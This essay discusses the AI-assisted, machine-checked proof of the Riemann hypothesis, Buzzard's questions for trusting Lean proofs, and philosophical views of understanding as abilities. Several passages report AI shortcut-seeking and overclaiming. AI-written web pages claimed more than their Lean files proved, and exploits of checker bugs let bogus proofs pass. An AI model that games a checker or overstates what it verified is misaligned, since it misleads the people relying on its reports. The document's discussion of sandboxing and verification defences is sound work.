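# What is lost when a result is verified but not understood

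## Certified results that nobody can explain

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann formulated the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of the prime numbers. It remained the most famous open problem in mathematics until November 2026, when a mathematician working with an AI system produced a proof. Computer programs have checked every step, and the people who ran them have no serious doubt that the proof is correct. On the day of its release, nobody could explain why it works. It is the best-known example of a verified result that people have good reason to accept but do not understand. The same thing can happen with an engineering design that passes all its tests or a plan that a checking program approves.

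### The theorem and its 17 million lines

A prime number, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11, has no divisors except one and itself. Primes get rarer as numbers get larger. No simple rule gives the next one, but mathematicians have long known that, on average, about one in ln x numbers near a large number x is prime. As Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the hypothesis is that the actual distribution of primes never differs too much from this expected pattern.

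To define "too far" exactly, let π(x) be the number of primes up to x, and Li(x) the number that the average density predicts. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the gap between π(x) and Li(x) never exceeds some constant times √x · ln x. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the prediction is off by about 38,000.

Riemann came to this through the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, which mathematicians extend to every complex number s except 1. (A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part.) The function equals zero at the negative even integers, called the "trivial" zeros, and at infinitely many other points. Each of those other zeros adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and the larger the zero's real part, the faster its wave grows. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2.

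On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note and a large archive of computer code, but no paper. He had worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines without a single comment, and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The important results are the last few theorems, which include the Riemann hypothesis and its analogue for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

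The code is in Lean, the proof assistant that mathematicians use most. A proof assistant is a program that checks whether each step of a proof, written in a strict formal language, follows from what came before. Lean dates from 2013, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents it as a relief from the repeated manual checking that mathematicians have always had to do. Users need to trust only a small core program, the kernel, which tests every step against the rules of Lean's logic. Any theorem whose proof passes this test is a consequence of the axioms, no matter how somebody found the proof.

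Alpöge wrote that he released only code because a prose version ran past 250,000 pages. Newspapers repeated the number, which was wrong. Three days later Alpöge described it on X as a joke, adding "I find big number extremely hilarious", as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Landymore gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which is still far more than anyone is going to read. Alpöge also apologised and conceded that the code contains a good deal of junk, according to Imperatrice (2026), in *« C’était une blague »*, but the correction did not affect the machine-checked proof.

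Computers checked the proof much faster than anyone could have read it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log, and by the evening of the release he had reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) that all 175,187 files compiled without error and that the final theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two independently built kernels also accepted the complete proof. One of them checked the exported file, which is about 62 gigabytes, in three and a quarter minutes on 64 processor threads.

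The next day, the communities that develop Lean and its main library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and the two communities had worked through four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in formalized mathematics, had raised nine days earlier on his Xena blog, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). One was whether the formal statement matches the informal one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before there was a proof, so nobody could have bent the definition to fit the proof. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of anything fishy was "approximately zero".

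### How far the explaining had got

The communities ended their statement by looking forward to work that would explain the new ideas in the proof. Buzzard told *The Register* more bluntly, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in *After the heroes*, McBurnett 2026). Alpöge had written in his note that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres 2026) includes predictions of this problem from the first hours. Konstantin Kakaes predicted in *Quanta* that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson predicted that distilling its ideas would take years.

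Some thought Alpöge should have waited. Brian Conrad of Stanford told *The New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof one does not fully understand. The number theorist who writes as Persiflage disagreed in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), asking whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. In Persiflage's view, Conrad's attitude comes from a time when a proof could not exist without its author understanding it, which is no longer the case. But Persiflage still tells students in the same post that understanding is the goal, and ends by saying that "now the work on RH can begin."

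That work moved quickly, and by early December people could say fairly precisely which part of the proof they could not explain. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), describes one hard estimate and two well-understood transformations of it. The estimate concerns a sum over primes minus its expected value. For every small ε, a suitable positive combination of such sums stays below x^(1/2+9ε) at every point x of certain windows, which run from Y to Y^(3/2) for arbitrarily large values of Y.

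If the estimate holds, no zero can have a real part β greater than 1/2, because such a zero would add to the sum a wave that grows roughly like x^β and eventually exceeds the bound. (The rigorous version uses the Mellin transform, a standard tool that turns each zero of zeta into a pole of another function, a point where that function blows up.) There are also no zeros to the left of the line, because a known symmetry of the zeta function pairs any zero there with one to the right. A graduate student in analytic number theory could learn this half of the argument.

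The other half is why the estimate holds, which the available explanations cover only in part. Working from Alpöge's note, Maier traces the guiding idea to a method that Stepanov used for the analogue of the hypothesis over finite fields. That method depends on polynomials that vanish to high multiplicity, that is, many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity. Claude suggested imitating it with a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions on one group to similar functions on another, and letting the chain grow like the square root of the length of the prime sum. Nobody can derive the bound from this description of the trick.

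Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo released a 164-page guide on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day, written with Claude and two other AI systems. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) sets out the limits of the longer guide, which deduces the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality for a weighted sum over prime powers and reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Meanwhile, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the code itself. McBurnett puts the shortened proof at about 300,000 lines, roughly 1/58 the length of the original. A Czech news item by miho, *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, gives 76,000 lines five days after the release, which may refer to a different version or way of counting. Rubinstein then wrote a 45-page outline of the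 shortened proof, and Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University wrote a 73-page account that lists the steps it still takes on trust.

*Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, in Plus Maths, reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof. The next day Olga Holtz posted *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), a short paper in which the hypothesis follows from a one-sided average of a prime sum, sampled at the fourth powers of whole numbers. But Holtz states that the paper does not derive the arithmetic bound it needs. Rubinstein and Holtz took different routes, but each stopped at an upper bound on a sum over primes for which the only complete argument was in Lean.

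### Knowing that and understanding why

A number theorist who read the communities' statement on 21 November knew that the hypothesis is true. Philosophers would call this "knowing that", as distinct from "understanding why", which means grasping the reason a result holds. The number theorist could use the theorem in any argument that needed it. But if a student had asked why a zero cannot lie off the line, the number theorist could only have answered that the programs accepted the proof. Philosophers disagree about what it means to grasp a reason, and one family of answers identifies it with having certain abilities.

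The knowledge in this case comes from a certificate, the object that a checker checks. For the Riemann hypothesis, it is the exported Lean proof. For an engineering design, it might be a record of tests, and for a plan, the sequence of steps that a program has validated. A certificate can be checked without understanding the result, which makes certificates useful but also allows a result to arrive without an explanation.

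A readable proof can still be wrong. Alpöge's long proof was correct, but nobody could follow it. On the day he released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI in ordinary mathematical prose. About ninety people and their coding agents began formalizing Masullo's proof in Lean. By McBurnett's account, they found 293 statements false as printed and showed that the whole claim rests on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

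A result is opaque to a person or community when they cannot understand why it holds, even if they can inspect every step. Anyone with enough disk space can download Alpöge's archive and look up any line, but which parts of the proof remain opaque depends on the reader. An analyst using Rubinstein's guide may see how the main inequality forces the zeros onto the line but have no idea where the inequality comes from. Someone who works on theta lifts might be in nearly the opposite position.

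Whether a proof is understood can depend on whether one asks about a person or a community. A commenter on Persiflage's post objected to Conrad that nobody understands the full proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem that mathematicians nonetheless accept. The comparison is fair for individuals. But people wrote that proof in pieces, and each understood at least the piece they worked on, so the community had a collective understanding that no single member had. Alpöge's archive came with no such collective understanding, and by McBurnett's account no human has read the code through.

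An opaque proof can also become understood over time. Mathematicians use the word "digestion" for the work of turning a correct proof into ideas that their community can explain, teach and reuse. Torres reports that Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results that appeared on 20 November by how digested they were. A readable proof about the Euler equations for fluid flow was the most digested, followed by a readable but incomplete one about the Navier–Stokes equations, and then the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean. Two weeks of work had already made the Riemann proof somewhat more digested.

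### Three situations

Unreadable certificates are common, and most of them don't harm anyone's understanding. One example is the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, and Anthropic announced a Lean version in September 2026. Claude had turned a 129-page proof into 13 million lines of code in 11 days, or about 100,000 lines per page (Udinmwen, 2026, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*). When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code, his computer ran out of memory, and he could compile it only after the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of RAM. Nobody will learn the theorem from that code, but nobody needs to, because specialists have the 129 pages and three decades of lectures and simplifications.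 The formalization gives them more assurance without reducing their understanding.

A formal proof need not follow the written proof it accompanies. Torres summarises a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's announced Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. In such a case the certificate supports the theorem, but the explanation that people read has to be checked separately.

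As of November, the Riemann hypothesis was a different case, because it had no readable proof alongside the unreadable one. The two archives look much the same. Claude wrote both in Lean, and one has 13 million lines and the other 17 million. A stranger could not tell from the size or style of the code that people understood one theorem and not the other.

The remaining case is designs and plans. Suppose a search program proposes an oddly bent wire as an antenna. Engineers build it, measure it in a test chamber, and find that it meets every requirement, but none of them can say why the bends are where they are. This resembles the Riemann case, except that the certificate is weaker. A proof covers every case its statement names, including cases nobody has thought of, while the tests cover only the frequencies and temperatures the engineers tried, and anything beyond those is extrapolation.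 A validated plan falls somewhere between the two. A program may have confirmed that each step is possible and that the last one reaches the goal, but only within a model of the warehouse or road network, and that model may be wrong. Not knowing why a design or plan works can therefore leave some doubt about whether it will keep working.

According to one argument, someone who has the certificate for a result but not the reason it holds lacks four abilities: generalizing the result, adapting it to a changed problem, spotting analogous errors in other work, and knowing where the result stops applying. Alpöge's theorems cover the zeta function and Dirichlet L-functions, and mathematicians conjecture the same thing for much broader families of L-functions. The number theorist who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because the checkers did, and who cannot say why the main inequality holds, seems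 badly placed to judge whether that inequality would hold for those families, what would have to change, or whether a colleague's similar-looking argument contains a fatal error. It would take a separate argument to show whether all four abilities are missing and whether they go missing together.

How much the missing abilities matter depends on what people later need to do. The number theorist may only ever need the theorem as stated, and then loses nothing, or may need the method next spring, by which time others could have understood the proof. The engineers with the bent-wire antenna are worse off if it has to work at a temperature they never tested.

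## What a check establishes and what it leaves to human judgement

A checker takes an object and a specification, which states exactly what the object has to be or do, and either accepts or rejects the object. It is sound if it accepts only objects that meet the specification. For the bent-wire antenna, the specification might be a minimum signal strength at each of a list of frequencies. For a plan, it is a starting state, a goal and a model of what each action does. For a proof, it is the statement to prove and the axioms that the proof may use. When a sound checker accepts an object, people learn only that the object meets the specification. They still have to judge whether the specification describes what they wanted, because the check doesn't test that.

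In Lean's logic, every statement is a type, roughly as programmers use the word for types such as "whole number" or "text", and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The kernel confirms that the object has the type. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore tells users to separate the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof, which is all a Lean check addresses, from the question of what its statement means.

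On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. According to Buzzard's Xena post, about 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not. OpenAI had warned in the release notes that some of the unformalized results "could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

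Buzzard wrote his four questions for people tempted to conclude either that the papers with Lean code must be right or that Lean checks mean little because Lean has had bugs and AI systems look for shortcuts.

### Does the formal statement match the intended one?

Buzzard begins with two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But in Lean the natural numbers start at 0, and when a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, the two sides are equal, so the statement is false. Requiring a, b and c to be positive fixes it. Lean compiles the faulty version without an error because the statement is well-formed, even though it is false.

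Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would discover this slip, because no proof of a false statement will compile. A slip that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the statement restricted n to multiples of 4. Fermat found a short proof of that case, so Lean would accept a proof, and anyone who read only the theorem's name would think the file contained Wiles's result.

An expert can read a two-line statement at a glance, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. They include definitions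 of the sporadic groups, the 26 groups that belong to none of the infinite families. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully.

Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. The theorem puts every finite simple group on a list, so if a mistake had replaced one sporadic group with something else, the real group would be missing, and the statement would be false and impossible to prove. But if a definition were so loose that it let in groups it should exclude, the theorem would be easier to prove, and a proof would be no evidence against that mistake.

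OpenAI's release contains a simpler kind of mismatch, in which the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard found around 38 such cases among the 290 theorems that came with code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI published the code to accompany the papers and never claimed that it stated every main theorem. Buzzard suspects that OpenAI released the papers before some of the formalizations were finished. Still, a reader who saw "Lean" beside the title of the Lech paper could easily have assumed that the conjecture itself had been checked.

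The same gap appears in much smaller projects. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website's audit of its own 26 Lean files using Buzzard's questions. The website is written by instances of an AI model. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved, and the site listed twenty more for later attention. In most of those twenty, the file proved something exact about its own definition, while the page described the real thing that the definition was supposed to represent. The kernels could not have found any of these errors, because the pages were in English.

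### Does the code compile, and does it prove that statement?

Lean source code is a set of instructions for building a proof. Until someone compiles it, there is no proof object for the kernel to check, so Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles. He runs AI-generated code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the machine, because the code could in principle delete files. Code that compiles now may not compile later. When Artificial Wasteland tried its files on the newest version of Lean, two of the 26 no longer compiled. They failed because the language had changed, which gave no new reason to doubt the two theorems. The instructions for rerunning one of them had not named a version.

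The third question is whether the code proves the theorem as stated, which it can fail to do even if it compiles. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of part of a proof, or add axioms. Someone could declare Fermat's Last Theorem as an axiom and then prove it in one line. The editor shows blue check marks beside a theorem even if its proof relies on an earlier lemma that contains a "sorry". The Lean Language Reference therefore recommends a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those behind its lemmas. For an honest, complete proof, the command should list at most the three standard axioms.

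Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how misleading the editor's check marks can be. Researchers at the security company, working with GPT-5.6, found an error in the low-level function that Lean uses to cut up strings of text. They exploited the error to write a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that the editor marked as checked. The kernel was not at fault, and the trick is visible in the proof's list of axioms.

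A determined cheat could also alter how Lean interprets the theorem statement. The Lean developers provide a tool called comparator to catch this. A person writes the statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, then checks outside the sandbox that the kernel accepts the proof and that the theorem matches the one in the trusted file. The manual recommends the same precautions for unreviewed AI-generated proofs as for malicious ones. Comparator leaves the person only the task of writing the trusted statement correctly.

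### Does the code exploit a bug in the checker?

Buzzard's last question would have seemed far-fetched until the summer of 2026. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. Collatz conjectured that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's proof was bogus, even though his file contained no "sorry" and was accepted by both Lean's official kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language.

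Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the error in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Lean users can define new types in terms of other types. When one such definition is nested inside another, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. If the inner definition had an unused parameter, the kernel left it out of the auxiliary type and never checked it. An attacker could put an ill-typed expression there and derive False, the statement with no proof. Everything follows from False in Lean's logic, so the attacker could then prove any statement, including Collatz and its negation. Three days after Kumar's post, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour.

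Nanoda checked the place that the official kernel skipped, but an older version accepted Kumar's file because the file also exploited an unrelated bug in Nanoda. Its developers had fixed that bug a week before the report. Comparator offered no protection either, according to the release notes in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

For a short time, nobody could rely on a Lean check of a proof from a source they did not trust, and a second kernel was a weaker safeguard than many had assumed. Ordinary proofs were at much less risk. The exploit needed code that passed a definition directly to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that would have caught the ill-typed expression, and a mathematician is unlikely to do that by accident. The logic that the kernel implements was not in question. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) later compared that logic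 with standard set theory plus the assumption that there are infinitely many very large sets called inaccessible cardinals. The two systems prove exactly the same formulas in the language of second-order arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and sets of them.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, argued that Lean's designers had put too much machinery into the kernel, where a mistake can produce contradictions, instead of building it outside the kernel from a few simple axioms. He also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. Two days later, de Moura partly answered this by reporting that a search with an OpenAI system specialized in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda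 caught all of them. But later Lean release notes record another false proof that both the kernel and nanoda accepted. Independent checkers help, but their errors are not fully independent of the kernel's.

The developers then set out to prove that a checker works. Joachim Breitner supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a kernel with a proof that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory and so cannot contain a contradiction, provided the set theory itself is consistent. De Moura (2026) announced it in October in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so the argument depends partly on the program it is meant to back up. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have bugs, so Breitner had AI translate con-leche into a second language, with another proof that the translation follows the same algorithm. At some point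 a person still has to trust a compiler and a computer, but by the time the Riemann proof appeared in November, there was much less to take on trust than in July. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people turned to the new kernel at once. Breitner also reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone had asked it to.

### Understanding the claim

If all four answers are favourable, nobody needs to read the proof to know that the theorem is true. As the software engineer Adam Langley writes in *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026), "once the statement is correct, the contents of its proof are irrelevant". Langley allows two exceptions. Some proofs are so complicated that checking them exhausts a computer's memory. And when programmers change a piece of verified software, they have to update its proof, which is easier if the proof has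 a sensible structure. Langley thinks that AI may largely remove the second exception by writing the new proof as well.

Checking cannot remove the condition at the start of Langley's sentence. Verification removes the need to understand the proof, but not the need to understand the claim. If nobody knew what the final line of Alpöge's archive meant, the kernel's acceptance would establish only that one string of symbols follows from others. People learn something about prime numbers from it because number theorists can read the formal statement, trace it to Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, and recognise the function that Riemann studied.

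How hard it is to check that a formal statement matches the intended theorem depends on the theorem. A schoolchild could do it for Fermat's Last Theorem, once warned that zero must be excluded. For the classification of finite simple groups, few people could master the thousands of lines of definitions. They can divide the work and test a definition indirectly by proving familiar facts from it. For instance, a formal definition of a sporadic group should yield a group with the known number of elements. But these tests work only if someone already knows the right answers.

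### Is accepting a check an appeal to authority?

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes results that have passed a Lean check. But in an essay for Proofs and Prompts, *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Friedman calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority", and does not claim to know that OpenAI's results are true without having studied them. The essay draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who refuses to believe anything until compelled. On Friedman's account, Lean mechanizes the sceptic, so a mathematician who receives only the verdict misses the dialogue.

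Friedman takes an example from the mathematician David Bessis, the theorem that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Anyone who tries to picture a line crossing a circle three times will fail, and failing will both convince them of the theorem and sharpen their mental picture of lines and circles. Reading that a program accepted the theorem does not sharpen that picture.

The usual reply is that anyone can rerun the check. In recent versions of Lean, a single command checks a whole project with the official kernel and four others, and de Moura asks users to report any disagreement between them. Someone who distrusts OpenAI or Anthropic can download the code and find out whether the company's claim about it is true. A listener who cannot follow an expert's reasons has no comparable way to test what the expert says.

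In practice, only people with enough computing power can repeat a check. De Moura mentions one project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and admits that the present method of rechecking with outside kernels will not scale that far. Most people will take the word of those who ran the check, as they already take the word of referees. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, note that referees do not always check long papers line by line, and that mathematicians often rely on an argument's "smell", an experienced reader's sense of whether it hangs together. A repeatable check by several programs is a better guarantee of truth than this kind of review.

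But the reply does not answer Friedman's main complaint. Someone who reruns the check a hundred times has excellent evidence that the theorem is true but still has not followed the reasoning. Klowden and Tao say that a proof with a good smell gives the reader a sense of which parts matter most and how the argument might extend to other settings, along with some confidence that a local error, such as a misplaced sign, can be repaired. Friedman's case is strongest as a point about understanding. It gives little reason to doubt the theorem, and Friedman does not use it that way.

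### Where the specification runs out

In mathematics, the specification can be complete. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis expresses exactly what a number theorist wants to know, so if the definitions are right, a proof has no other requirement to meet.

kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes a night of attacks on a data-compression program backed by Lean proofs. Claude ran 16 programs that fed it malformed input more than 105 million times in all, and found four inputs that crashed it and one memory error. The article concludes that none of this contradicted the proofs. Of the two underlying bugs, one came from a requirement that nobody had written down. The other was in the runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run, which the proofs assumed to be correct.

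Physical designs and plans are even further from the mathematical case, because people can write down only the requirements they think of. In a warehouse, a program may confirm that a sequence of moves takes every pallet to its bay on time and without a collision. If nobody included fire doors in the model, the plan will pass even if it leaves a pallet in front of one for an hour.

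## Understanding as a set of abilities

Philosophers have long studied the difference between knowing that something is so and understanding why. They often discuss a case that Duncan Pritchard introduced. In the version in Sullivan (2017), *Understanding*, a house burns down, and the fire marshal traces the fire to a box of old 9-volt batteries, which sparked and ignited the cardboard. The homeowner remembers touching such a battery with his tongue as a child and feeling a jolt. He sees how the fire started and how tape over the terminals would have prevented it. He tells his young daughter only that old batteries caught fire. She trusts him, and he is right, so she knows what caused the fire, but she doesn't know how a battery could start one. Most philosophers who discuss the case say that she does not understand why the house burned down, and a few say that she understands very little.

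Perhaps the father can do things that his daughter can't, or perhaps he just knows more than she does. Much of the dispute about understanding is over which of these explains why he understands and she doesn't.

### Six things a person can do

Alison Hills has worked out the ability view in the most detail. She holds that someone who understands why something is so has the relation between the fact and its reason under control, and she calls this "cognitive control". Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, quotes her conditions. Let p be the fact and q the reason for it. A person who understands why p believes that p and that q is why p, and in the right circumstances can:

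1. follow someone else's explanation of why p;
2. explain it in their own words;
3. work out from q that p is true, or probably true;
4. do the same for a similar pair, working out p′ from q′;
5. start from p and find the right explanation, q;
6. start from p′ and find its right explanation, q′.

Abilities 1, 2, 3 and 5 concern the fire itself, while 4 and 6 concern similar cases. Suppose a neighbour keeps loose 9-volt batteries in a drawer full of newspaper. The homeowner should be able to conclude that the drawer may catch fire (ability 4) and, if it does, suspect the batteries (ability 6). His daughter could follow a simple explanation and pass it on to a friend, but she probably couldn't draw either conclusion about the drawer.

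Hills had already used similar cases to separate knowing from understanding in ethics. Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* recounts her example of someone who learns from a reliable authority that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on modern farms. If that is true, this person knows both that eating meat is wrong and why. But they may still be unable to say whether it is wrong to eat fish, or animals reared in better conditions.

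People who hold only a certificate for a result supposedly lack four abilities. Two of them, generalizing the result and adapting it to a changed problem, fall under numbers 4 and 6 on Hills's list. Hills does not list the other two, spotting analogous errors and knowing where the result stops applying. But consistently drawing the right conclusions about similar cases seems to require noticing when a case is not similar enough.

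### From single facts to theories and proofs

Hills writes about understanding why one particular thing is so. Henk de Regt focuses more on how scientists use a theory to understand a phenomenon. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, de Regt and Dieks (2003) proposed that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without calculating exactly. Anyone who pictures a gas as molecules bouncing off the walls of its container can tell that heating a sealed tin will raise the pressure inside, even if they can't say by how much. On this account, scientists understand a phenomenon if there is an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is consistent.

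Whether a theory passes the test depends on the context, including the skills scientists have, and can change over time. De Regt (2015) adds in *Scientific understanding* that intelligibility matters more than truth, so scientists can gain understanding from an idealized or even fictional model if they can use it to predict how a system will behave.

In *The Mark of Understanding*, Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2021) criticize the words "without calculating exactly." They see nothing wrong with exact calculation, and suspect that de Regt really wants to exclude people who calculate without knowing what they are doing. The engineers with the bent-wire antenna are a difficult case. They know the theory of radio waves well and find it intelligible, and a simulation will give them the signal strength at any frequency. But they don't find the antenna itself intelligible, because they can't say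 beforehand what straightening one bend would do.

The logician and philosopher Jeremy Avigad has argued for two decades that mathematical understanding is a set of abilities. *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) describes reasoning as a series of steps towards a goal. At each step, a mathematician could introduce a new object, recall a definition or draw any of a huge number of conclusions, nearly all of them useless. Avigad takes understanding to be whatever guides the choice. He treats knowledge as the stock of definitions, theorems and proofs that people have at a given moment, and understanding as what enables them to use it and add to it.

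Avigad gives Riemann's zeta function as an example. Riemann defined the function and derived some of its properties. In 1896 Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin used that work to prove the prime number theorem, which gives the average density of the primes. When mathematicians say that Riemann advanced their understanding, they largely mean that he made it possible for others to prove the theorem.

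In 2008, Avigad listed the abilities involved in understanding an individual proof. His list, which Delarivière and Van Kerkhove reproduce, is longer than Hills's and closer to what mathematicians do. By his account, someone who understands a proof can fill in details for a sceptic, outline the argument, separate its key ideas from the routine steps, and recast it in other terms. They can also suggest generalizations, indicate where the proof needs each hypothesis, and perhaps give a counterexample that shows what goes wrong without it. The list therefore includes knowing where a result stops applying.

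Checking each line of a proof does not by itself give someone these abilities. Avigad quotes Henri Poincaré, who asked in 1908 whether understanding a demonstration means checking that each of its syllogisms obeys the rules. Poincaré thought that this would satisfy some people, but that most also want to know "why they are linked together in one order rather than in another". Lean's kernel does this kind of checking. A patient person could check all of Alpöge's code in the same way, and might end up convinced of the theorem but with no idea why anyone would have tried those steps.

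### Recovering the plan of a proof

Hamami and Morris, in *Understanding in Mathematics*, turn Poincaré's remark into a definition: a person understands a proof if and only if they have been able to rationally reconstruct its plan. They take the notion of a plan from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who thinks of it as a general intention that a person breaks down into more specific ones. The plan of a proof is a tree with the intention to prove the theorem at the top. Each intention that the proof's author can't carry out directly branches into more specific intentions that together would achieve it, and the branches end in single inferences.

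They illustrate this with a proof that n² + 3n is even for every integer n. If n is even, write it as 2k, and the expression becomes 2(2k² + 3k). If n is odd, write it as 2k + 1, and the expression becomes 2(2k² + 5k + 2). Both are even. At the top of the tree is the intention to prove the result for every n. Below it are the intentions to prove it for even n, prove it for odd n, and infer it for all n. The first two branch again into rewriting n and doing the algebra.

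To reconstruct the plan, the reader has to recover the tree, a step Hamami and Morris call tracking, and reproduce the reasoning that led from each intention to the ones below it. That reasoning shows why someone who wanted to prove this would split the integers into even and odd. One good reason is that whether n² + 3n is even can depend only on whether n is. A reader who sees this can also tell that any other odd number could replace the 3, and that 4 could not, because n = 1 would then give 5. A reader who has only checked the algebra may notice neither fact.

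For the Riemann hypothesis, people have made more progress in tracking the argument than in explaining the reasons for it. A program can list which lemmas each theorem in Alpöge's archive uses, and Rubinstein's guide shows something like the upper branches of a tree. But in November, nobody could yet reproduce the reasoning that would lead a mathematician who wanted that inequality to choose those branches.

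This account covers understanding a proof, which is not quite the same as understanding why a theorem is true, although Hamami and Morris think people mostly reach the second through the first. They also define understanding as having completed a process, so, read strictly, their definition still covers a mathematician who reconstructed the plan twenty years ago and has since forgotten it. Avigad's list would exclude that mathematician, who could no longer do the things on it.

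### Why not a feeling or a state of mind?

All these authors connect understanding with abilities, but not all of them say that it consists in abilities. Hills leaves open whether the abilities make up understanding or result from it, though she prefers the first view. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove commit themselves to the view that "S understands X" amounts to saying that S has enough of the abilities appropriate to X in the context. They call abilities the "mark" of understanding, meaning the feature by which people should decide whether someone has it.

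They reject the feeling of understanding as a candidate, as nearly everyone in this literature does. People can understand something without any special feeling, and can have the feeling when they are wrong. The philosopher J. D. Trout attributes the false feeling to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, which leads people to overestimate what they could have worked out beforehand.

A more serious possibility is that understanding is a state of mind. A person may understand why the square root of 2 is irrational when they have the right mental representation of it, with the abilities being only symptoms. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove reply that nobody can observe another person's representations. Historians have no doubt that Euclid understood geometry because they judge by what he did. People also can't say which representation is right without asking what it would enable a person to do.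 If a brilliant geometer turned out to have quite different mental pictures from everyone else, people would widen their idea of the right pictures rather than conclude that the geometer didn't understand geometry.

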